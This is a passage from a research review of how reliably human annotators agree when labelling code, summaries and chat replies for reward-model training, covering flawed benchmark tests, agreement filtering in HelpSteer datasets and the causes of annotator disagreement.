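To check the votes, the researchers drew 470 of these sessions at random. Two experts with more than five years' experience in the relevant languages ran every program and cast their own votes without seeing which models had written the programs. They had ten minutes for each session.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voter | 80.4% | 0.61 |
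| Second expert and original voter | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| First expert and second expert | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The experts agreed with the original voters about as often as with each other. This is reassuring because many visitors seem to have tested the programs only briefly. In 72% of the recorded sessions with a running program, the visitor interacted with it for 30 seconds or less.

Visitors could also vote for a tie or call both programs bad, and Zhuo and colleagues don't explain how they counted those votes in the comparison. All three kappas imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which is what two evenly used options would produce, so the comparison probably included only votes that picked a winner. If so, the agreement between the experts implies a maximum accuracy of between 83% and 91% for a reward model.

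Because each vote was a choice between two options, we can also separate votes the experts disagreed about from votes neither expert supported. The experts disagreed with each other on 16.8% of sessions, or about 79, and in each of those the original voter must have sided with one of them. The second expert agreed with the original votes 5.6 points more often than the first, so voters must have sided with the second expert in about 53 of these sessions and with the first in about 26. Both experts therefore backed the original vote on about 75% of sessions and both rejected it on about 8%. The 8% are the best candidates for mistakes by visitors, while the 16.8% are more likely to be close calls.

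Experts still disagreed after running the programs, which doesn't give a single right answer as a test does. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to programs that both worked but differed in how they handled unusual inputs, error messages or the order of steps for the user. For example, an expert who tries a misspelt date may prefer a different program from one who never makes that mistake. The researchers argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably, which seems likely for web pages and games. However, the study can't show how much running the programs raised agreement, because no group of experts judged the same sessions from the code alone.

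### Patches and review comments

Software engineers were studying how reliably people judge code before anyone trained reward models on it. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) recruited 35 professional developers for *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* to judge 189 patches, which are small changes meant to fix a bug. Eight automatic repair tools had produced the patches for 13 Java projects. Five developers compared each patch with the fix that the project's own programmers had written, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two were equivalent.

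The mean kappa between pairs of the five developers was 0.69. All five gave the same answer on 62% of the patches, or 82% if "I don't know" answers are ignored. This agreement is fairly high, but the developers could see the correct fix. An annotator who compares two new programs has no such reference and must work out what a correct program would do.

A small follow-up suggests that many of the disagreements were slips. The researchers asked 11 developers who had differed from the majority on a patch to look at it again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. The other three gave reasons for keeping theirs. One pointed to a small difference that others might ignore. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the request itself may have made them doubt their first answer.

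The people who built the repair tools had also labelled the patches, including those from their own tools. Their labels matched the developers' majority label on 89% of patches. They accepted ten patches that most of the developers rejected, rejected two that most accepted, and were unsure about nine more. Bias towards their own tools could explain this leniency, though some of the patches came from competitors.

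Agreement is lower when developers judge comments about code. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three expert developers sort 60 review comments that an AI agent wrote about proposed changes to real software. Each change had one known bug, and the experts decided whether each comment identified that bug, made another valid suggestion or was noise. Two experts gave the same label between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the pair.

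With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be 33%, so this range corresponds to kappas of about 0.2 to 0.6. Each figure has a standard error of around six points because there were only 60 comments. The experts knew what the bug was, but they still had to decide whether any other remark was worth a programmer's time. One comment warned that new code would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, which is useful only if the project still supports those versions. These labels describe single comments, so they can't be compared directly with choices between two programs.

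### Wrong code that passes

The patches in the 2018 study also show how weak tests can be. Automatic repair tools search for a change that makes a project's tests pass. One of the eight tools, Kali, only deletes statements that might be faulty. Developers reached a majority verdict on 187 patches and rejected 152 of them (81%), although nearly all of the rejected patches had passed the existing tests.

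Le and colleagues then tried to catch the bad patches with extra tests, which two programs generated automatically using the project's own fix as the reference. Each program caught about a fifth of the patches that most developers had rejected, and together they caught 51, or about a third. Most developers had rejected every patch that either program flagged. Failing these tests was therefore strong evidence of a bug, but passing them was little evidence that a patch was correct.

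Tests still accept incorrect patches, although test generators have presumably improved since 2018 and current language models write more plausible patches than a tool that deletes lines. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tests on existing benchmarks accept up to 28.4% of incorrect patches because the tests cover too little of what the code should do. This doesn't contradict the 81%, which is the share of passing patches that are wrong. That share can be very high even with decent tests if a tool produces hardly any correct patches.

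### Right code that fails

A test can also check for something the user didn't ask for. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicate names from a list, and the hidden test passes only if the names are returned in alphabetical order. A program that keeps them in their original order does everything the user asked but fails the test.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a reported issue, and tests decide whether it has succeeded. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems, and at least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

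OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them, and models can fail a problem because its tests reject correct solutions. The audit found that about 82 of the 138, or 59%, were flawed. If the other 362 problems in the benchmark were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16%. The true rate is at least that and probably well below 59%. Guan and colleagues write that nearly 60% of the benchmark's tests are flawed, but the audit supports that figure only for the problems it examined.

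In another audit in 2026, OpenAI judged that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, were broken. This figure is a better guide than 59.4% to how often a benchmark task is flawed, because it refers to the public tasks in general. A flawed test may still accept many correct programs, so neither figure is the share of correct programs that tests reject.

The usual check on a benchmark's tests doesn't find this flaw. Guan and colleagues ran each problem's tests on the original code and on the official fix, and removed 34 of 523 problems (6.5%) because the results were not as expected. That is a much smaller share than either audit found. A test that accepts only the official fix passes this check, because the check tries no other correct solution.

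### How a false pass becomes a flipped label

Some teams use test results to build preference pairs for training, choosing the program that passes and rejecting the one that fails. For example, a user might ask for a function that counts the digits in a whole number and reports an error if the number is negative.

To count a number's digits, Program A divides the number by ten until nothing is left and counts the steps. It gives the right answer for 7, 42 and 1,000, but for zero it takes no steps and returns 0 instead of 1. Program B turns the number into text and measures its length, which works for zero too.

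The tests include 7, 42 and 1,000 but not zero, so program A passes. If program B also passes, the tests don't distinguish between them. The team may drop the pair or break the tie another way, such as by preferring the faster program. If program A is faster, the false pass results in a flipped label.

The label can also flip without a tie-break. Suppose one test requires the exact error message "negative input", which the user never mentioned. Program A happens to use those words, but program B reports "number must not be negative". A passes and B fails, so the dataset records the broken program as better than the working one. Adding zero to the tests and accepting any error message would reverse the label.

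Human annotators might not catch an error in a program. CodePrefBench includes a pair in which one program is wrong only when the input is zero, and the annotators could not tell which program was better.

The calculation for a whole dataset needs two rates. Let f be the probability that a wrong program passes and r the probability that a right program fails. If test errors are independent, the tests label a pair of one right and one wrong program correctly with probability (1 − f)(1 − r) and the wrong way round with probability f × r. Otherwise both programs pass or both fail, and there is no label. The flip rate among labelled pairs is therefore:

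ε = f·r / ((1 − f)(1 − r) + f·r)

If f is 28%, close to the worst figure that Guan and colleagues cite, and r is an invented 10%, the tests label 65% of such pairs correctly, reverse 3% and leave 32% unlabelled. Only about 4% of the labelled pairs are reversed, because without a tie-break the tests must be wrong about both programs to reverse a pair.

That low rate is misleading if many pairs contain two wrong programs or two right ones. A single test error gives such a pair a winner, even though neither program is more correct. How often this happens depends on how often the model that wrote the programs gets the task right. The table uses the same two error rates.

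| Share of programs that are right | Labels that compare right with wrong | Labels that compare two wrong programs | Labels that compare two right programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 73% | less than 1% |
| 50% | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 90% | 45% | 1% | 54% |

False passes create most of the labels on tasks that a model rarely solves, and false failures create most of them on tasks that it nearly always solves. Execution labels are most trustworthy on tasks that the model solves about half the time.

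The table probably overstates the problem, because test errors are not independent. If the tests never try zero, all programs that fail only on zero will pass, and any two of them will tie instead of producing a label. A wrong program that passes most tests may also be closer to working than one that crashes at once, in which case preferring it is not pure noise. But such a label would still train the reward model to score a wrong program above another for passing a test it should have failed.

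### Two programs that both pass

Even perfect tests would often fail to show which of two correct programs is better. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted small bugs into working Python functions and asked language models to repair them. One function needed a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that nobody had asked for. The one-line fix and the rewrite both passed all five tests, so both would get the same execution label, even though a project maintainer would have to read all 60 new lines before accepting the rewrite.

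Programmers can agree closely about such differences. Three annotators with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of repairs that had passed the tests, without knowing where the repairs came from. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 on which repair was easier to review and 0.85 on which was more faithful to the original code. The researchers asked these two narrow questions instead of one about overall quality, and the size of a change is easy to see. They did not ask whether the annotators would accept either repair into a real project, where the annotators might also have valued some of the extra checks.

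A simple measurement could replace much of this labelling. Zhu and colleagues counted how much more code each repair changed than the smallest possible fix. In 95% of the cases where the annotators reached a decision, most of them found the repair with the smaller count easier to review. The count is less reliable as a test of whether an edit was necessary. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs that changed far more than the minimum, 82% of those that allowed a clear verdict contained unnecessary edits, but the other 18% were valid alternative fixes. A reward model trained always to prefer the smaller change would score these valid fixes too low.

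## Can agreement rates from different domains be compared?

Most agreement rates for chat replies, summaries and code can't be compared directly, because researchers asked different questions, offered different numbers of answer options and discarded different labels before calculating agreement. The table lists these conditions beside the main figures. It also includes one dataset not yet described, *BeaverTails*, for which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers rank replies to deliberately provocative questions twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

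| Study | What people judged | Who was compared | Options and ties | Selection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, 2018 | Correctness of patches | Developers with each other | Yes, no, don't know | Correct fix shown | kappa 0.69 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | Annotators with each other | Best of four, no ties | Weak annotators dropped | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Annotators with each other | Nine-point scale | Weak annotators dropped | 72% |
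| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Annotators with researchers | Two | Weakest preferences dropped | 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Replies overall | Annotators with each other | Ranking of 4 to 9 replies | Very unclear prompts skipped | 72.6% |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Helpfulness; safety | Annotators with each other | Separate rankings | Batches inspected | 69.0%; 66.5% |
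| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Helpfulness; harmlessness | Annotators with each other | Separate rankings | Labels reviewed | 62.4%; 60.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Replies overall | Experts with each other | Ties counted; ties left out | Questions meant to separate chatbots | 63%; 81% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Helpfulness; harmlessness | Students with each other | Two, no ties | Equal and very unequal pairs removed | 70%; 86% |
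| Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | Correctness of code | Majority of three developers with known answers | Ties earn half a point | Only pairs with a clear winner | 84.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2025 | Running programs | Experts with each other | Probably two, ties left out | Random sample | 83.2% |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026 | Summaries | Annotators with each other | Scores from 1 to 5 | Inconsistent annotators excluded | alpha 0.70–0.84 |
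| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Code repairs: ease of review; faithfulness | Annotators with each other | Choice between two repairs | Only repairs that passed tests | kappa 0.69; 0.85 |

The same percentage can represent quite different levels of agreement, depending on how many options annotators had. With two equally common options, 63% agreement is a kappa of 0.26, but with three it is about 0.45. With four, the 46% from 2019 gives the same kappa as 64% with two, even though it looks much worse than 63%.

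### How the counting rules change the figure

Correcting for chance doesn't make every figure comparable. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 responses when there were two classes and on 78.1% when there were three. Kappa also fell, from 0.71 to 0.60, probably because a middle class adds borderline decisions.

Agreement rates also depend on whether researchers compare an annotator with one other person or with a majority. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two experts agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% with ties left out. When they compared individual experts with the majority vote, those rates rose to 81% and 90%. Some of that increase may be automatic, since an expert's own vote can be part of the majority.

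Agreement can depend more on whether annotators judge one reply or compare two than on whether they are judging harm or helpfulness. The crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a single reply was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two replies was less harmful. Their agreement on helpfulness rankings was 1.5 points higher, at 62.4%. A study that reported only the safety label for harm and the ranking for helpfulness would make harm seem easier to judge, with agreement 19 points higher.

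### From 0.389 to 0.878

The widest gap of this kind is between two figures for the same chat replies, which come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators for the dataset through Scale AI. At least three annotators scored each reply on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The same annotators then compared the two replies directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) published those comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

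For the direct comparison, annotators rated one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero for ties. They could also reject both replies as invalid. The agreement figures below are all quadratic-weighted kappas.

| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Preferences inferred from the scores, all annotations | 0.389 |
| Direct preferences, before filtering | 0.489 |
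| After keeping the three closest answers and dropping pairs where they span more than two points | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

The 0.389 comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which infers each annotator's preference by subtracting their score for one reply from their score for the other, and includes the pairs that the public release left out. Moving from inferred to direct preferences accounts for about a fifth of the total rise, and nearly three-quarters comes from keeping the closest answers and dropping the widest disagreements.

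Part of the first step may reflect a real advantage of direct comparison, because an annotator who prefers one reply can still give both the same score. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found higher agreement for direct comparisons than for scores in a matched test, although its five experts were judging paintings. Among the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, who judged chat replies, agreement was almost the same for both methods.

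Suppose four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three answers are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the filter removes the pair. If a fifth annotator answers 1, the closest three become 1, 2 and 3, which span only two points. The pair then stays in the dataset with an average of 2, and the dataset doesn't show that two annotators preferred the other reply.

Any pair with five valid answers passes this test, because at least three of the five people must favour the same reply, and three answers on the same side of the scale can't be more than two points apart. Even if five people each picked one of the six options at random, keeping the closest three answers would produce a weighted kappa of 0.82 if the two opposite "slightly better" answers count as one step apart, or 0.89 if they count as two.

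The annotators were clearly not guessing. Their kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, and the researchers dropped only 10% of pairs, whereas three random answers would fail the test 72% of the time. But a reader who saw only the 0.843 couldn't rule out guessing.

The last step removes every remaining disagreement about the winner. After the earlier filter, two of the three remaining answers can favour opposite replies only if both say "slightly better". Any mixture of those answers averages to a third of a point in either direction, which rounds to zero. The researchers exclude the 22% of pairs whose average rounds to zero, describing them as low-confidence preferences that could add noise to training. On every remaining pair, the retained annotators chose the same reply, so raw agreement on the winner is 100% by construction. The 0.878 is below 1 only because they differed on how much better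 that reply was.

An accuracy ceiling calculated from the 100% agreement left after filtering would also be 100%, but it would apply only to the retained answers on the retained pairs. A new annotator could still agree with the people whose answers the filter removed.

Filtering also raised the agreement on HelpSteer2's original scores. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after several improvements and 0.791 in the release. Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, which may have made annotators more consistent. But they also kept only the three annotators who agreed most closely, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and finally dropped about 10% of the samples. The filtering excluded roughly half of all annotations. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from better labelling and how much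 came from filtering.

Unfiltered weighted kappas for chat replies are much closer together, ranging from about 0.27 to 0.49. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair directly and could declare a tie. The students' kappas were 0.38 and 0.40, and HelpSteer2's were 0.389 and 0.489. It would make more sense to compare a new domain with this range than with 0.878.

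### One procedure for several domains

NVIDIA applied nearly the same filter to general chat, STEM, code and multilingual requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports these weighted kappas for more than 40,000 pairs. The last column is a rough estimate of the average squared distance between two annotators' answers, calculated from the kappa and the spread of the combined preferences.

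| Domain | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preferences | Estimated squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.04 | 0.87 |
| STEM | 0.894 | 2.06 | 0.90 |
| Code | 0.897 | 1.92 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 1.70 | 0.83 |

The first three kappas are nearly identical, but they were calculated after the filter had removed pairs on which the three closest answers were far apart. They therefore don't show that people find code as easy to judge as conversation. The share of pairs removed in each domain would be a better measure of the original disagreement.

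Kappa is lower for the multilingual data, but annotators' answers were no further apart than for general chat. The multilingual annotators used the ends of the scale less often, which reduces the disagreement expected by chance, so the same distance between answers lowers kappa more. A company called Translated managed these annotators, while Scale AI managed the others. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that simpler multilingual requests produced smaller differences between replies.

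The domains also had different annotators and standards. NVIDIA required annotators to have relevant degrees for STEM, software engineering experience for code and fluency for the multilingual requests. The code annotators considered comments and coding style as well as the usual qualities, so their 0.897 reflects more than agreement on correctness.

The paper also compares its overall kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset. The 0.890 includes pairs with an average of zero, but the earlier paper dropped such pairs before calculating 0.878. With them included, the older dataset's kappa appears to be 0.843.

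*HREF*, a test of how well models follow instructions, gives a cleaner comparison because the same group of people judged every category and the researchers kept their disagreements. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 annotators and collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of responses. Each pair compared one of 32 models with the same strong model, Llama 3.1 405B. Annotators could declare a tie but did so only 4.9% of the time.

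The researchers compared each annotator's answer with the most common answer among the other three. They scored simple rules the same way, including one that always chose the shorter reply.

| Type of request | Annotator matches the others | Shorter reply matches the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over numerical data | 74.3% | 53.5% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% | 57.6% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 71.9% | 65.6% |
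| Fact checking | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| Rewriting | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| Classification | 69.8% | 52.9% |
| Creative and other writing | 66.3% | 49.0% |
| Summarisation | 63.4% | 56.6% |
| Combining several documents | 62.8% | 42.8% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% | 43.8% |
| Open questions | 59.5% | 61.6% |
| All requests | 67.0% | 53.2% |

These figures aren't ordinary agreement rates between two annotators. If we ignore ties, the overall 67.0% corresponds to two annotators agreeing 62% to 67% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement comes from random flips or evenly split pairs.

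Lyu and colleagues attribute higher agreement to answers that people can verify, and lower agreement to replies that differ in content, detail and tone at once. A question about how much sales rose from January to February has a right answer, while a list of ideas can be good in several ways. Open questions fit this explanation less well, because one of the examples asks whether tomatoes contain MSG, which people can verify. If both models answer correctly, annotators may have to choose between a short answer and a long one. Always choosing the shorter reply predicted the other annotators' choice slightly better than another annotator did.

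If the categories were about the same size, each rate would have a standard error of at least three points. The 15-point difference between numerical reasoning and open questions is therefore probably real, even though they are the two extremes of 11 categories. The summarisation rate can't be distinguished from the overall average.

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* also uses one rating procedure for several tasks, and finds the lowest overall agreement for paraphrases (0.70 to 0.77) and some of the highest for headlines and translations (around 0.88 or more). Its agreement index doesn't correct for chance, so a task in which nearly every output gets a top rating tends to show high agreement. Paraphrases received lower ratings on average, which left more room for disagreement.

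### Which differences hold up

The best-supported difference in agreement is between requests with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. It appears in *HREF* with the same annotators, the same options and no filtering by agreement. However, this division doesn't match the usual domains, since a chat request can ask for a sum or a poem.

Even this difference may come partly from the choice of pairs. *HREF* used the same models for every task, but the weaker ones may have made more obvious mistakes with numbers than with open questions, which would make the numerical pairs easier to judge. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) found a related problem with a German version of MT-Bench, where the models performed too poorly on mathematics, reasoning and coding for a useful comparison.

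The evidence doesn't show whether annotators generally agree more on helpfulness or harmlessness. Agreement was slightly higher for helpfulness in both Peking University studies, but 16 points higher for harmlessness in Zhou and colleagues' study, which had different kinds of pairs. Agreement was also similar for summaries (72%) and chat replies (72.6%) in the two OpenAI projects.

Experts who ran the programs agreed on code 83% of the time, close to the 81% agreement on chat replies when ties are excluded. The 84.9% figure for code correctness measures accuracy against known answers, so it isn't evidence that programmers agree with each other more than other annotators do.

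Pair selection could easily create differences of this size. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 95% agreement on comparisons between image captions and attributes this partly to large differences in quality. By contrast, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kept only the two best research reports for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner teach a model less. Even careful experts may often disagree about such close pairs. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time, slightly less than OpenAI's contractors did on chat replies.

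To settle the question, a study would need to have the same annotators judge chat replies, summaries and code on the same scale. They would all need to be able to program, which would make them less typical judges of ordinary conversation. Each annotator would work independently, and the researchers would publish every label, including ties and labels from annotators who often disagreed with the rest.

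The two responses in each pair would also need to differ in quality by a similar amount across domains, measured without the annotators' votes. Matching pairs by how often annotators agreed on them would erase the difference being studied. Researchers could take a good response and plant one, two or three errors in a copy, such as a wrong date in a chat reply, a swapped name in a summary or a bug in a function. They could then compare how quickly agreement rises with the number of errors in each domain. One bug may be more serious than one wrong date, so outside experts would first have to rate the severity of the errors. A separate set of unaltered pairs would show how much annotators disagree when the choice is mainly a matter of taste.

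With two labels per pair and agreement near 72%, the study would need about 1,270 pairs in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in agreement. At the 7.8 minutes per label that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues recorded, labelling the code pairs alone would take about 330 hours.

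## How much disagreement comes from ambiguous tasks rather than mistakes?

Annotators seem to disagree about chat replies more because of taste and unclear requests than because of mistakes, but nobody has measured precisely how much each contributes. Researchers have tried to separate the causes by reading disputed pairs, asking the same annotator twice, letting annotators review each other's reasons, and asking about one attribute at a time. Each method misses some kinds of mistake.

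### Reading the disputed pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025) is the most detailed attempt to categorise the causes of disagreement. Its researchers obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators who could call one reply slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each scored by three to five annotators, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. Agreement was low in both, with weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

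The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless every answer was a tie or only a slight preference. Of the pairs in MultiPref, 39% diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Part of this gap may arise because MultiPref had more annotators per pair, and so more chances for disagreement. If annotators reversed 9% of their answers at random, three annotators would disagree on about 25% of pairs and four on about 31%.

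To find out why people disagreed, the researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? | 38% | 44% |
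| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Write a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | An oddly spelled sum | 4% | 4% |
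| One reply complies, the other refuses | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | Name an algorithm from number theory | 14% | 24% |

The PostgreSQL request shows how an unclear prompt can lead careful annotators to disagree. One reply describes what a database server does, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. The user could have wanted either.

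The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, so many pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator errors. They say that more than 75% were influenced by factors such as length, technical depth or different readings of an unclear request.

### How much error could the coding miss?

The last row of the table covers mistakes in the replies, not mistakes by annotators. Two annotators can both notice an invented fact but disagree about how much it matters, which is a difference of judgement. A misclick leaves no trace in the text, so a coder who reads the pair later may notice that one reply is longer and wrongly attribute the disagreement to length.

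Misclicks and misreadings alone seem unlikely to explain the disagreement in MultiPref. If every pair had a clear winner and annotators reversed 12% of their answers at random, four annotators would disagree on 40% of pairs, about the share that diverged there. But weighted kappa would then be about 0.58, assuming annotators favoured each side equally often, and MultiPref's is 0.268. Slips alone would have to reverse nearly a quarter of all answers to bring kappa that low, which seems too many for people who were paying attention.

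Coders can also miss factual errors. In the number theory example, one reply recommends a method for factoring numbers and the other a method for listing primes, and neither method does what the user asked. The researchers caught this, but a coder who didn't know the subject might have noticed only a difference in technical depth. If coders overlooked half of the pairs in which an error mattered, the true shares of such pairs would be 28% for MultiPref and 48% for HelpSteer2.

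The samples were small too. If the frequencies come from the 50 newly coded pairs, the 95% confidence interval for errors runs from 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers coded only disputed pairs, so they can't show that differences in style made people disagree. Most chat replies differ in length or format, and coders would probably find the same differences in many pairs that annotators agreed on.

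The coders also disagreed with each other. When the researchers compared complete sets of causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so two coders may have given different sets for up to four pairs in ten. Alpha was slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.62, because it counts overlapping sets as partial agreement.

Some evidence in the same study counts against carelessness. In 74 of the 178 diverging pairs in MultiPref's test set, and 69 of the 147 in HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator rated the first reply significantly better and at least one other rated the second significantly better. An annotator who was unsure, or who clicked one step away from the intended answer, would rarely end up at the opposite end of the scale, but one who missed a serious error could. The claim that most disagreement isn't error is therefore fairly safe for MultiPref but less so for HelpSteer2,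 where hidden errors could bring the share of disagreement due to error close to half.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice can distinguish firm preferences from indecision, but not from mistakes they make both times. For example, someone who doesn't know that hot water shrinks wool will prefer the answer that recommends a hot wash each time they see the pair.

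In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
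| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Agreement of 68% is low for people who knew exactly what they had wanted from the question. Two different annotators agree about as often in many studies of chat replies. However, participants could also answer "about the same", so the other 32% were not all reversals. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the main dataset. If they were equally common in the repeats, participants switched sides on only about 14% of the comparisons. The sample is small, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

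The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" answers for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. This probably removed many unstable labels, but also many pairs where users had a real but mild preference.

Each person judged replies to their own questions, so the test can't show how much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. That would require measuring both disagreement between people and individual inconsistency on the same pairs of replies. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closer, although its annotators rated how similar two replies were instead of choosing the better one. Their ratings were stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. Different annotators agreed more about similarity of form than of meaning. These results suggest that people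 had lasting differences in how they read the replies.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looked for lasting differences between annotators without repeating any items. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each decision. Pairwise kappa was only 0.31 to 0.41. The annotators used the labels at different rates, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction".

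A classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and from averages of 50 examples by the same person 96% of the time. Writing habits such as explanation length probably contributed a great deal to this accuracy. The 96% therefore shows that annotators had recognisable styles, but it is weaker evidence that they held firm and different views about the labels.

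Annotators who are each perfectly consistent may still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, but recording each person's taste wouldn't solve the problem, because the instructions need fixing.

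Repeat tests are better at finding non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic study in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and many of their answers were close to random. They argue that non-attitudes are more likely in judgements of harm or political neutrality than in choices between a good reply and a poor one.

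In one analysis of existing ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had made only random errors, the average should have moved much less. But the shift doesn't show which verdict was right, and the annotators who were kept may differ from those removed in more than consistency.

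### Reviewing each other's reasons

Stiennon and colleagues' 95% agreement after discussion doesn't show how many of the original disagreements were errors, because discussion can make people conform. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses a procedure that puts less pressure on annotators to agree. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. Without seeing who had written them, they then judged whether the explanation made sense for the label in all 1,933 combinations, including their own. They didn't have to settle on a single answer.

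A label was probably a mistake if its annotator later rejects their own explanation for it, but if annotators accept explanations for two different labels, both readings are probably reasonable. Having annotators review explanations could also work for preference pairs. Suppose one annotator chose summary B because summary A gives the wrong date, and another chose A because it is shorter. Reviewers could check the date and reject the first reason if it was false, while most would accept the second as a matter of taste.

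Reviewers can't reject an error that none of them notices, and annotators' stated reasons are not always reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two replies and then justify their choice. On a fifth of the trials, they saw the reply they had rejected presented as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

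One participant chose a reply that correctly linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu interprets the results as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. Participants may instead have forgotten which reply they had chosen, because they couldn't see both replies when they wrote their reasons. The experiment shows that people can give a confident reason for a choice they never made, so researchers should be careful about using stated reasons to distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. It doesn't show that participants would have chosen differently if they had compared the pair again.

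### Asking about one attribute at a time

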